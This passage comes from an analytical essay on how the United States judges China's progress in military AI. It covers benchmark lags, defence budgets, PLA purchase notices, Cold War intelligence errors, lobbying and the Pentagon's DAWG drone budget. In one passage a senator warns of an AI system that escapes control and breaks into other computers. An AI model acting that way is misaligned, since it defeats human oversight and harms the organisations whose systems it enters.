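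Later estimates are mostly shorter than eight months. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated a Chinese model released in June as equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December, a lag of six months. In hacking and cyber defence, the Chinese model matched an American one from February. Small decisions about method still affected the result. The model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a special prompt from its developer. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

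By the newest overall estimate, open-weight models are about three months behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) took the best open-weight model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, and looked for the first publicly released closed model to reach its score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had done so 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published Kimi's weights. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the next release, so an official can make the gap look longer or shorter by choosing when to measure it.

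Raschka's figures also show why the gap between open and closed models is a poor proxy for the gap between China and the United States. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, about three months more than Kimi. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

Estimates of the lag in cyber operations, the military use closest to what the tests measure, are somewhat longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Alexander Barry of Epoch AI estimated that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a gap of 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 8 December it reported, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that the Chinese model matched an American one from June on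 three new simulated networks, though neither could complete the hardest. A lag of 6 to 12 months was a reasonable summary in May but looked too long for most purposes by December.

### From a model to a weapon

Even a perfect measurement of public models would not show a budget committee which country has the better weapons. Turning a model into a weapon takes sensors, data links, a chip small enough to fly, tests and troops who know how to use the result. Benchmarks do not measure how long this takes, though the delay can determine which side fields a capability first. As a hypothetical example, suppose American companies are eight months ahead, but US forces need 24 months to put a new model into service and Chinese forces need 12. The PLA would then have that level of AI in service 20 months after the first American model reached it, four months before US forces did.

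The tests also leave out most of what an enemy does. In July the British and American institutes had Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack once in ten attempts. But unlike a real target, the network had no defenders and imposed no penalty for setting off alarms.

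A report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts China's lag at 3 to 12 months. It appeared in Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). The report considers the leading Chinese models good enough for intelligence analysis and operational planning, but their energy use and slow responses had kept the PLA from deploying them widely. A drone that must recognise a ship before a missile hits it needs a small, fast program, which may depend little on the technology in the newest chatbots.

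Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reach a similar conclusion by looking at China in *China's Military AI Wish List*. They accept that China trails in the most advanced models but deny that this means the US military will be better at using AI. Michael told the senators that 1.4 million of the Pentagon's 3 million people had used its generative AI tools, up from 80,000 before it introduced a department-wide platform. That growth is fast, but the figure counts people who have tried the tools, which is little evidence of whether the tools would help them in a war.

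### Military spending

China's official defence budget for 2025 was a little under $250 billion. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which tries to apply one definition of military spending to every country, estimated that China spent $336 billion that year, about a third more. The official budget for 2026 is about 1.91 trillion yuan, or $277 billion.

Most of that difference comes from items outside the official defence budget. SIPRI adds the paramilitary People's Armed Police, the coast guard, some military research and payments to former soldiers. It finds some of these figures in other Chinese budgets and estimates others. The Pentagon has made a larger and less precise correction, judging in December 2024 that China spends 40 to 90 per cent more than it announces.

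Prices are a separate problem. The $277 billion figure uses the market exchange rate, about 6.9 yuan to the dollar. But a Chinese soldier costs far less than an American one, so the same dollars pay for more soldiers in China. Purchasing power parity corrects for this by using the number of yuan needed to buy in China what one dollar buys in the United States. Suppose that number is 4.

| Conversion of 1.91 trillion yuan | Result |
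|---|---|
| Everything at 6.9 yuan to the dollar | $277 billion |
| One third at 4 yuan, the rest at 6.9 | $344 billion |
| Everything at 4 yuan to the dollar | $478 billion |

The middle row is the most defensible. Pay and living costs took just under a third of the official budget in 2017, the last year China published a full breakdown in a defence white paper, and local prices clearly apply to them. Local prices apply much less to imported chips. Weapons made in China fall somewhere in between, and nobody outside the country knows their prices well. The result is close to SIPRI's only by coincidence, since SIPRI uses market exchange rates and gets its higher total by adding items to the official budget. Correcting for both local prices and the added items, by raising $344 billion by the third or so that SIPRI adds, would give about $460 billion. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise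 Institute, another Washington think tank, made both kinds of correction and arrived at $711 billion for 2022.

Legislators can therefore choose between estimates of China's military spending that differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, each with some logic behind it. None of the estimates shows AI spending separately. They are better evidence of whether China can afford a long competition than of whether it has a particular weapon, and a single year's budget leaves out everything bought with earlier budgets.

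### Purchase notices and patents

The PLA, like other armed forces, publishes some of its contracts. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) used these to study what it buys and from whom in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, also from CSET. They used keywords and a language model to find 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA had awarded in 2023 and 2024, and checked a sample by hand. They defined "AI-related" broadly, including autonomous vehicles, data processing and some logistics.

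There were 1,560 winners. Of the 15 largest, 11 were state-owned companies or research institutes with old military ties. But among the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, almost three quarters were companies that did not report any state ownership, and two thirds of those companies had been founded after 2010. China has been trying for years to draw civilian firms into defence work, a policy it calls military-civil fusion. The notices suggest that it has had some success, but they don't show whether the policy was the cause, and a company that reports no state ownership may still not be independent of the state.

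The 2,090 notices that gave a value came to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. McFaul and colleagues had no access to classified contracts, and they warn that their data almost certainly understate the total. The gap between their figure and the $58.5 billion that the Trump administration requested for AI and networks therefore doesn't show that China spends very little.

Growth is equally hard to measure. The number of notices rose from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20 per cent, although the study gives 16. Their value rose by 12.5 per cent. McFaul and colleagues interpret this as a significant expansion, which fits China's declared plans. But a comparison of two years is weak evidence, and a change in which contracts the PLA chose to publish could produce the same increases.

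For their later study of what the PLA asked for, Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years and read a large part of them closely, concentrating on command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many others concerned finding American ships and submarines or countering satellites. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a related request for a command system that would run on DeepSeek's model and control groups of unmanned vehicles.

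These requests are good evidence of what the PLA wants and also evidence of what it lacks, since an army has less reason to ask for a tool it already has and likes. Most were for small projects, often with three to six months to deliver, which looks more like experimenting than equipping an army. Probasco and colleagues say they do not know which projects worked or which the PLA adopted. They withhold references to individual requests because the material is sensitive, and the requests are no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check their reading.

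Probasco and colleagues also largely left out requests for robots and autonomous vehicles, which they plan to cover later. Defenders of the $54.6 billion request for DAWG would therefore find little in their study about Chinese drone swarms, the capability most similar to what the money would buy.

Patent counts are a poor guide to a rival's progress in military AI, even though patents are plentiful and easy to count. The World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for patents, found that inventors in China filed more than 38,000 generative AI patents between 2014 and 2023, about six times as many as inventors in the United States. Yet comparisons of generative AI models put China behind the United States. A patent doesn't show that an idea works or that an army has bought it, and Chinese universities and local governments long rewarded filing for its own sake. Patent counts also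 usually omit secret military inventions.

### The Pentagon's annual report

Congress requires the Pentagon to report each year on China's armed forces. The 2025 edition is dated 23 December, according to Andrew Erickson's *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (2025). The Pentagon's report matters more than most estimates because officials can cite it as the government's agreed view, and the Pentagon can draw on secret intelligence even when it can't reveal it.

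The report's finding on AI was modest and concerned companies and universities. DefenseScoop (2025) quotes it as crediting China's "commercial and academic AI sectors" with progress on language models in 2024 that narrowed the gap with the leading American models. The finding was also a year old when Congress received it, a long time given that estimates of China's lag range from three to eight months. On the military side, Small Wars Journal carries an assessment that China is still speeding up its development of military AI and has nearly doubled its announced defence budget since Xi Jinping's first full year as party leader.

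China's leaders want the technology. RAND (2026), an American research organisation, explains that the PLA sees AI as the core of "intelligentization", a priority of Xi's that is meant to help it match or surpass the US military by mid-century. The obstacles are also well documented. According to Erickson, the Pentagon's findings include the widespread removal of generals and admirals, and the sinking of a navy vessel at its own pier. Probasco and colleagues add that China's state-owned arms makers have struggled to develop the technologies the PLA needs, so the PLA has turned to commercial firms.

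The PLA also doubts its own officers. For about a decade its press has complained of the "five incapables": commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand what their superiors intend, make a decision, deploy their troops or deal with surprises. Probasco and colleagues see this distrust as one reason the PLA is so interested in AI that advises commanders. The PLA may be overstating the problem, because armies sometimes exaggerate their faults to impose discipline or win money for reform. Still, a Chinese purchase of decision software can be a sign of weakness, and an American official who cites it as proof of a Chinese lead may be wrong.

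### The bomber gap and the missile gap

No one can yet check most estimates of Chinese military AI, whereas evidence from archives, satellites and defectors has since confirmed or corrected many estimates of Soviet forces.

| American estimate | What it forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers, 1955–56 | 500 to 800 by about 1960, depending on the estimate | Fewer than 200 |
| Intercontinental missiles, February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 | Four operational launch pads |
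| First Soviet atomic bomb, July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953 | August 1949 |

The bomber forecast was partly the result of a trick. At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, ten of the new long-range bombers that NATO called Bisons flew past the stands, turned round out of sight and came back with eight more, so foreign observers thought they had seen 28. The larger error came later, when analysts estimated how many bombers Soviet factories could make and assumed that the Soviet Union would make that many. But the Bison had too little range for a return trip to most American targets, and Soviet leaders put their money into missiles. From July 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet airfields, and the pictures showed far fewer bombers than there would have been if the forecasts had been right.

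Much the same happened with missiles. American analysts knew from the launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 that the Soviet Union had a rocket able to reach the United States. In August 1958 they estimated that it could have 500 such missiles by 1961 or 1962. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged such estimates by boasting of mass production. U-2 flights covered only part of the country and ended in May 1960, when the Soviet Union shot one down, so for a time analysts could neither locate the missiles nor prove that they did not exist. The Air Force, which was buying missiles of its own, gave the highest forecasts, and the Army and Navy gave much lower ones.

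Better photographs from the first spy satellites showed that the United States was ahead in missiles. In September 1961 American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, which was still too high. The Soviet rocket was huge, took many hours to prepare and needed a vast launch site, so Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a better design.

In both cases analysts had a roughly accurate idea of what the Soviet Union could build but misjudged what it chose to build. Any argument that infers the size of China's military drone fleets from its factory capacity has the same weakness. China makes most of the world's small commercial drones and could certainly make a great many military ones, but only knowing how many it has ordered, and for which units, would support a forecast.

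### Dangers that estimates missed

Estimates of the Soviet atomic bomb programme erred in the opposite direction, predicting progress that was too slow. In July 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought the Soviet Union might have a bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, but most probably in mid-1953. It repeated those dates on 20 September 1949, although the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb on 29 August and an American aircraft had already picked up the radioactive debris.

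American analysts had assumed that a shortage of uranium would slow the programme, and they underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union could find ore at home and in Eastern Europe. They also didn't know how much spies had helped. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, had passed on details of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists built a close copy. A country that copies can skip years of failed experiments, so the time the leader needed is a poor guide to the time the follower will need. Michael has complained of similar copying today, by Chinese developers who distil American models, and this is one of the better reasons to distrust a comfortable estimate of the American lead.

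The Soviet biological weapons programme was a worse surprise. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972, and soon afterwards built a large secret programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. American officials had suspicions, especially after an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found that plausible. Tens of thousands of people had worked in the programme, but its scale became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

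Photographs could correct exaggerated counts of bombers and early intercontinental missiles, because bombers need runways and those missiles needed railway lines. Most military AI is harder to identify by sight, much as a fermenter that makes anthrax is hard to tell from one that makes vaccine. This also makes limits on military AI hard to verify. A targeting program can run on ordinary computers in an ordinary office, and the PLA's public notices will never include its most sensitive contracts. Estimates that rely on what China publishes can therefore overstate the progress of its models, because companies choose which results to advertise, and understate that of its secret military software.

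Correcting for one mistake can lead analysts into the opposite one. In the 1960s, after fears of a missile gap had proved unfounded, American defence secretaries made new forecasts of Soviet deployments. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared these forecasts with what the Soviet Union had deployed and found that most were too low. With Iraq, the underestimate came first. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than American agencies had believed. In 2002 the same agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Iraq had no such stockpiles and no active nuclear programme, but analysts who remembered the earlier surprise had taken the lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment.

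## Who makes the argument and whom it persuades

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development of AI, first Dario Amodei of Anthropic and later Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* (2026), an article in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava that draws on Politico, reports that the Pentagon refused to slow its own work, including on military AI, arguing that a slower pace would let America's adversaries gain ground. Troy Meink, the secretary of the Air Force, said that winning the AI race was probably one of the country's most important tasks, both militarily and economically, and that the United States could not lose it.

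Meink talked about how much winning matters. In the remarks Népszava quotes, he did not estimate how far a slowdown would set back US forces or consider whether rivals might slow down too.

People who make the arms-race argument usually gain something if others accept it, such as a larger budget, a contract or a lighter rule. That does not make the argument false. A drone maker would call drones essential whether or not they were, so its word is weak evidence either way, and judging the claim requires evidence the company does not control, such as results in combat. The same applies to people who argue for restraint.

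### Officials and the armed services

Even defence officials who are not greedy have reason to overstate a danger, because they may have to explain a lost battle if they buy too little, whereas few voters will notice the money wasted if they buy too much. A dangerous rival also helps officials get money and authority from Congress.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum ordering the armed forces to become "AI-first". *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) notes that the memorandum mentions "the AI arms race" only in passing, in a sentence about designing systems so that parts are quick to replace. Singh objects that staff cannot question a premise contained in an order. But few departments argue their case in an order, and this memorandum had a classified annex that may contain some evidence.

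On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, dismissed a former Anthropic researcher's warning about AI as "fear of data centers, fear of change" (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). He also said that the Pentagon needed to use software for all lawful purposes "in an unconstrained way". His department was in court with Anthropic at the time over limits on how it could use the company's models, so he had reason to play down warnings from people linked to the company.

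The armed services compete for money, and each can cite a rival country's progress in its own field, as the Air Force did during the missile gap. But officers also have to fight with whatever the Pentagon buys. In May 2026, some military leaders were urging caution about battlefield AI while the Pentagon pushed for it (Associated Press, *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution*, 2026). Cautious officers may also be protecting an interest, perhaps in the ships and aircraft that cheap drones would replace.

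It is hard to attribute a single, consistent argument to the administration as a whole. *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (Sanger, Volz and colleagues, 2026) describes its approach to AI as driven "more by whim and influence than an articulated set of principles". The administration's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, which Slotkin challenged at the May hearing, is difficult to explain if fear of China determines all its decisions.

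### Arms makers and their investors

The argument brings the older arms makers larger budgets, but newer companies also use it against them. In October 2024 Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the data-analysis company Palantir, published an essay declaring a "state of undeclared emergency". He argued that mergers had ruined the defence industry and that the threat from China required speed and deregulation, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026). Toh and Ayoub report in *The Business of Military AI* (2026) that Sankar has also blamed excessive regulation and bureaucracy for the West having "empirically lost deterrence" against China.

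If rules caused the West to fall behind China, removing them would help it catch up and would also help Palantir sell more. Still, Sankar's complaint has some basis in Palantir's experience. In 2016 the company had to sue the government before it could win an Army contract, relying on a law that requires the Pentagon to look for commercial products before building its own.

Toh and Ayoub work at the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute that favours tighter oversight of military AI. They give figures for two old contractors and two new ones, including Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. The last column shows lobbying spending as a share of defence revenue.

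| Company | Defence revenue, fiscal 2025 | Lobbying, 2025 | Lobbying per $1,000 of defence revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | $76 billion | $11.7 million | $0.15 |
| RTX | $35 billion | $10.6 million | $0.30 |
| Palantir | $903 million | $4.4 million | $4.87 |
| Anduril | $912 million | $1.7 million | $1.86 |

The old contractors still spend far more on lobbying in total, but Palantir spends about 30 times as much as Lockheed per dollar of defence sales. This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because lobbying totals cover every subject and Palantir also sells to other agencies and to private companies. The trend since 2020 is clearer, with Palantir roughly doubling its lobbying and Anduril tripling its own, while Lockheed and RTX have cut theirs slightly.

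The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists looked at nine AI companies with Pentagon business, which together had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for that work in the last fiscal year. Over a decade, they raised their spending on defence lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million, which is still less than Lockheed alone spends.

Investors have a stake in future contracts as well as current ones. In February 2026 the stock market valued Palantir at $324 billion, about 360 times its defence revenue for the year. A funding round valued Anduril at $60 billion, about 66 times its own defence revenue. Palantir's other customers account for part of its price, but valuations like these make sense only if sales keep growing for years. Venture capital investment in defence technology rose from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025. Those investors need the Pentagon to keep buying, and a long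 competition with China would give it the best reason to.

### AI companies

Companies that build general AI models, for which defence is one business among many, have used the argument mostly to ask for lighter regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples from March 2025, when the White House was asking for advice on AI policy. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that AI laws passed by individual states could undermine national security. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but also asked for agencies able to test powerful models quickly.

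People sometimes make the argument about matters far from defence. In his notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, Mark Zuckerberg warned that breaking up Facebook would "strengthen Chinese companies". The effect of a breakup on the balance of military power would be hard to trace.

In July 2023 Amodei told Congress that a pause in American development would only hand AI's power to "adversaries who do not share our values". Three years later he was calling for a slowdown. He may have changed his mind because AI had advanced so much, but a slowdown that applied to everyone would also be easier for a leading company to accept than for one trying to catch up. His interests alone are therefore not enough to determine which position was right.

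### Moves between government and industry

Some of the people who make the argument have worked in both government and the defence industry. Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defence, co-founded a private equity firm that invests heavily in Pentagon contractors. Michael Obadal left Anduril to become under secretary of the Army, where he oversees the service's acquisition strategy. In 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives, including Sankar, as reserve lieutenant colonels to advise on AI.

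Defence officials also move into investment. Gonzalez, a professor at San José State University, counted at least fifty former defence officials working in venture capital and private equity by April 2024. An official who hopes for such a job has a reason to please investors, even if nobody mentions the job.

There is a good case for some of this movement, because much AI expertise is in companies, and a department that employed nobody from them would be easier to mislead. There are also safeguards. Obadal has said he will give up his remaining Anduril stock and stay out of most matters that affect the company's finances, and the Army says its four executives will have no part in its contracts with private companies. These safeguards deal with particular contracts and have less effect on an adviser's general belief that the country needs more AI, and sooner.

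Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, is probably the best example of how much influence arms-race reasoning can have. He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018 to advance American leadership in AI. The commission urged faster adoption of military AI and more spending on it, and in 2021 Congress wrote more than 100 of its recommendations into law with support from both parties. Schmidt was investing in AI start-ups through his own firm at the time, which drew criticism.

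### Congress

Republicans and Democrats mostly agree that China is a dangerous rival in AI, but they disagree more about how to regulate the technology. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" without European-style regulation. Democrats, including Slotkin, more often argue that well-designed guardrails help the United States to lead.

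The call for a slowdown in September 2026 tested that agreement. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, said an AI system that escapes control and breaks into other computers is as dangerous to the Pentagon as to any other organisation. He accused the department of shirking its duty to assess the risk. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, called for immediate legislation on AI. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, had long wanted a slowdown to protect jobs. Trump sided with the Pentagon, saying people would stay in control of advanced AI.

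Senators of both parties supported oversight. In October, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reported on their bill, which would have the defence secretary set new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

Legislators have local jobs and political donations to consider. Arms makers have long spread their factories across congressional districts, and Anduril, a Californian company, has opened plants in Mississippi and Georgia and announced others in Ohio and Rhode Island. The nine companies in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' analysis, together with their employees, gave about 60 per cent more in 2024 than in 2022 to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy. Part of the rise may be because 2024 was a presidential election year.

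In August 2025 investors and AI companies also founded Leading the Future, a super PAC, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It opposes politicians "looking to slow down AI deployment". These figures do not prove that money changed a vote, because donors tend to support people who already agree with them. But a well-funded threat to oppose cautious candidates could still affect members who have received no donations.

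### Critics and think tanks

Critics of the argument also have interests. In *Profits of War*, Hartung and Semler argue that officers and arms makers together promote spending that serves their own ends, often regardless of the country's security needs. In April, The Nation (2026) published a similar complaint that the Pentagon was using China to justify removing almost all the normal controls on a new technology. Groups and magazines like these depend on donors and readers who already distrust the Pentagon. The advocacy group Public Citizen wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons and wants the Pentagon to pay for AI out of its existing budget, so evidence of a real Chinese lead would be unwelcome to the group.

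Critics have much less money than the companies they criticise. Large defence firms spend far more on lobbying than organisations concerned with civil rights or the risks of AI, according to Truthout's *Once a niche topic in federal lobbying*. Some critics also have something to lose personally because they work for AI companies. Nearly 1,000 Google employees and about a hundred from OpenAI signed a letter asking their employers not to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight.

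To support their claim, Hartung and Semler also need an independent account of what American security requires, which is as hard to establish as the threat itself. It is much easier to show that a contractor profits from a weapon than that the country does not need it.

Think tanks supply arguments to both camps. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues that moving the Pentagon's AI office under its research chief would create more bureaucracy just when the forces need to adopt AI on a large scale. Several Washington think tanks, including CSIS and the Center for a New American Security, list arms makers among their donors. That is a reason to check their figures, and unlike most officials, they publish enough detail for others to do so.

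### Research on race talk

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talking about an AI race can be dangerous even if nobody is racing. Such talk can crowd out the slower discussion needed to make AI safe and widely beneficial. It can also start a real race, in which developers cut corners on safety and governments come closer to conflict. They also warned that winning the race could concentrate power in very few hands.

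In the assurance game, talk could have this effect because planners who hear a rival speak of the need to win whatever the consequences have reason to expect no restraint. Planners also watch budgets, factories and exercises. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh identified a plausible danger, but they did not measure how much words add to what a rival can already see.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues argued in 2020 that mistrust between cultures over AI owes more to misunderstanding, and less to real disagreement, than people often suppose. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he, like Rendall and colleagues, found little evidence that China was racing the United States towards superintelligence and warned that talk of a race could bring one about. His criticism applies less to ordinary military AI, which the PLA's purchases and requests show China is pursuing.

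Abiri focuses more on how people use the idea of a race than on whether one exists. He argues that it works as a case against regulation, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country tries to win first and deal with safety later. This case assumes, he says, that a lead gained through speed will last, that safety rules substantially slow innovation, and that racing without safeguards leaves the country safer overall. He rejects all three. Against the first, he cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months.

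His second point, that good rules need not slow innovation, rests largely on research about environmental regulation. One review he cites found that such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. Weapons testing may be different, and a budget committee would need evidence from weapons programmes before relying on the comparison. His first point also has limits, because although models spread quickly, a lead in trained units and working drones may last longer than a lead in test scores. If followers catch up within months, a country that slows down could lose its lead just as fast, though it could hope to regain it.

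Abiri's job teaching law at Peking University does not refute his argument, though an opponent might cite it against him. Palantir's revenue does not refute Sankar's argument either.

Political scientists use "threat inflation" for claims that make a danger seem larger or more urgent than a disinterested analysis would. In a 2004 study of how the Bush administration won support for invading Iraq, Chaim Kaufmann asked why open debate had failed to correct exaggerated claims. He pointed to the president's control over intelligence and authority in foreign affairs, the weakness of the press and the opposition, and the shock of the September 11 attacks. Some of these conditions also hold for military AI, since the executive branch controls most of the intelligence about China's military and few politicians want to look weak on China. However, outsiders can test Chinese AI models for themselves,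 which they could not do with Iraq's supposed weapons.

Exaggeration need not be deliberate. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argued that common mental biases tend to favour hawkish advice. For instance, people tend to blame a rival's hostile acts on its character but their own on circumstances, and to be too confident of success. They did not conclude that hawks are usually wrong, and the British politicians who were hawkish about Hitler in the 1930s were right to distrust him.

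### Secret evidence

Supporters of the argument can reasonably reply that the rivalry with China is real and that officials have seen evidence their critics have not. In July 2023 intelligence and defence officials gave about 70 senators a classified briefing on AI. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic majority leader, called it a "wake up call", according to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A ‘Candid, Wake Up Call,’ Schumer Says*.

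Secret evidence can reveal programmes that no public source would show, but American officials also had secret evidence when they misjudged Soviet missiles and Iraqi weapons. A classified briefing is more likely to show what China is building than whether a particular rule would slow the United States down. Slotkin still defended her guardrails bill after her own classified briefing.

A practical compromise is to let people with clearances but no stake in the programme check the evidence. Congressional staff can do some of this, if the department shows them the intelligence behind a claim as well as the claim itself.

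### Survey experiments

The argument also seems to persuade voters. Early polls that asked Americans about autonomous weapons without any context found widespread opposition. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who later worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, used two survey experiments to test how context changes opinion. Support for developing the weapons was significantly higher when people believed other countries or armed groups were developing them. People were also much more willing to use the weapons when this would protect American troops.

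People can want their country to keep up in military AI and also support limits on it. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults and asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI so it doesn't fall behind China, and whether it should work with China to avoid an arms race. Many people agreed with both. A poll with only the first question could therefore make the public look more hostile to restraint than it is.

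Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka found in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024) that Americans' support for autonomous weapons depended significantly on how error-prone they thought the weapons were compared with human-operated systems. Advocates of longer testing could cite that finding as readily as advocates of speed could cite Horowitz's.

All three studies tested the general public. Members of Congress have already heard about China from officials, lobbyists and colleagues, so one more sentence about a rival would probably persuade them less.

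### Britain and the rest of Europe

British ministers make the argument mainly about Russia, citing the war in Ukraine as evidence. The government's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 presented Russia as the immediate threat and concluded from the war that armed forces have to adopt new technology much faster. It promised a "digital targeting web" linking sensors and weapons by 2027, and set aside a tenth of the equipment budget for novel technologies. Ministers also promoted the spending as a source of jobs. They have much more direct evidence than American officials do, because British officers can study Russia's use of drones in Ukraine, whereas nobody has seen the PLA's AI in a major war.

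EU officials also use the arms-race argument to oppose dependence on the United States. In a defence white paper of March 2025, the European Commission described a global technology race alongside a new arms race, and it called for joint purchases and a stronger European industry. Officials have less need to use the argument against regulation because, as Constantin points out, the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. They use it mainly to raise money and direct it to European companies. Investors have responded, and venture capital for European defence rose by around 130 per cent in 2025, according to Phenomenal World (2026). A European drone maker can now argue that governments need drones because of Russia and should buy them from a European company to reduce their dependence on the United States.

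## How claims about rivals become budget lines

The budget request for DAWG, the Pentagon's autonomous warfare office, is an unusually clear example of how a claim about rivals turns into money. DAWG took over from Replicator, a Biden-era programme to acquire thousands of cheap drones, mainly for the Pacific. It received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for 2027, about 242 times as much.

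That multiple exaggerates the change in drone spending, because DAWG was a young office and nearly all drone money went through other parts of the department. On 21 April, Jules Hurst, who was performing the duties of the Pentagon's comptroller, told reporters that the budget would triple spending on drones and counter-drone weapons (Department of War transcript, *Honorable Jay Hurst and Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney Hold Press Briefing*). He gave the new total as $53.6 billion plus a further $21 billion, so the same things must have received about a third of that, roughly $25 billion, the year before. Tripling a budget of that size in one year is still a very large increase.

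DAWG's share of the request depends on the total used.

| Total requested for fiscal 2027 | Amount | DAWG's share |
|---|---|---|
| National defence, all agencies | $1,500 billion | 3.6% |
| The Pentagon alone | $1,450 billion | 3.8% |
| The Pentagon's reconciliation request | $350 billion | 15.3% |
| The Pentagon's research, development and testing | $343.7 billion | 15.9% |

The White House (2026) uses the first total, which includes defence work outside the Pentagon, such as the Energy Department's nuclear weapons programme. The last comes from the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare* puts DAWG at nearly 15 per cent of the reconciliation request. Some reports put it at 15 per cent of the whole defence budget, which would be $225 billion, but they have probably confused the two.

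Only $1 billion of DAWG's money was in the base budget, which Congress funds through its yearly bills. The other $53.6 billion, or 98 per cent, depended on a reconciliation law that did not yet exist. Hurst gave three reasons for this choice: the department would have more freedom over when to commit the money, the increase would happen only once, and the technology was changing quickly.

The first and third reasons make sense for drones, which can become outdated between a budget request and delivery. The second fits poorly with a long competition against China. Drones crash and wear out, and $4.3 billion of the request was for the people, training and upkeep needed to operate them. Those costs would continue after the one-time money ran out.

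### What the department said about China

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists the $53.6 billion under the heading "Drone Dominance". The general justification, only a few sentences long, cites "lessons learned from recent conflicts", names no rival, and refers readers to further information at a higher classification.

The previous year's equivalent, the Department of Defense's *DoD FY2026 Mandatory Funding Overview*, presented a request for $113.3 billion partly as a way to combat "China's unprecedented military buildup". The 2027 request was three times as large, but its introduction mentioned only an "ever-changing global environment". An introduction is weak evidence of what planners believed, and the change in wording may reflect diplomacy. Still, the department did not justify the larger request with a stronger public claim about China.

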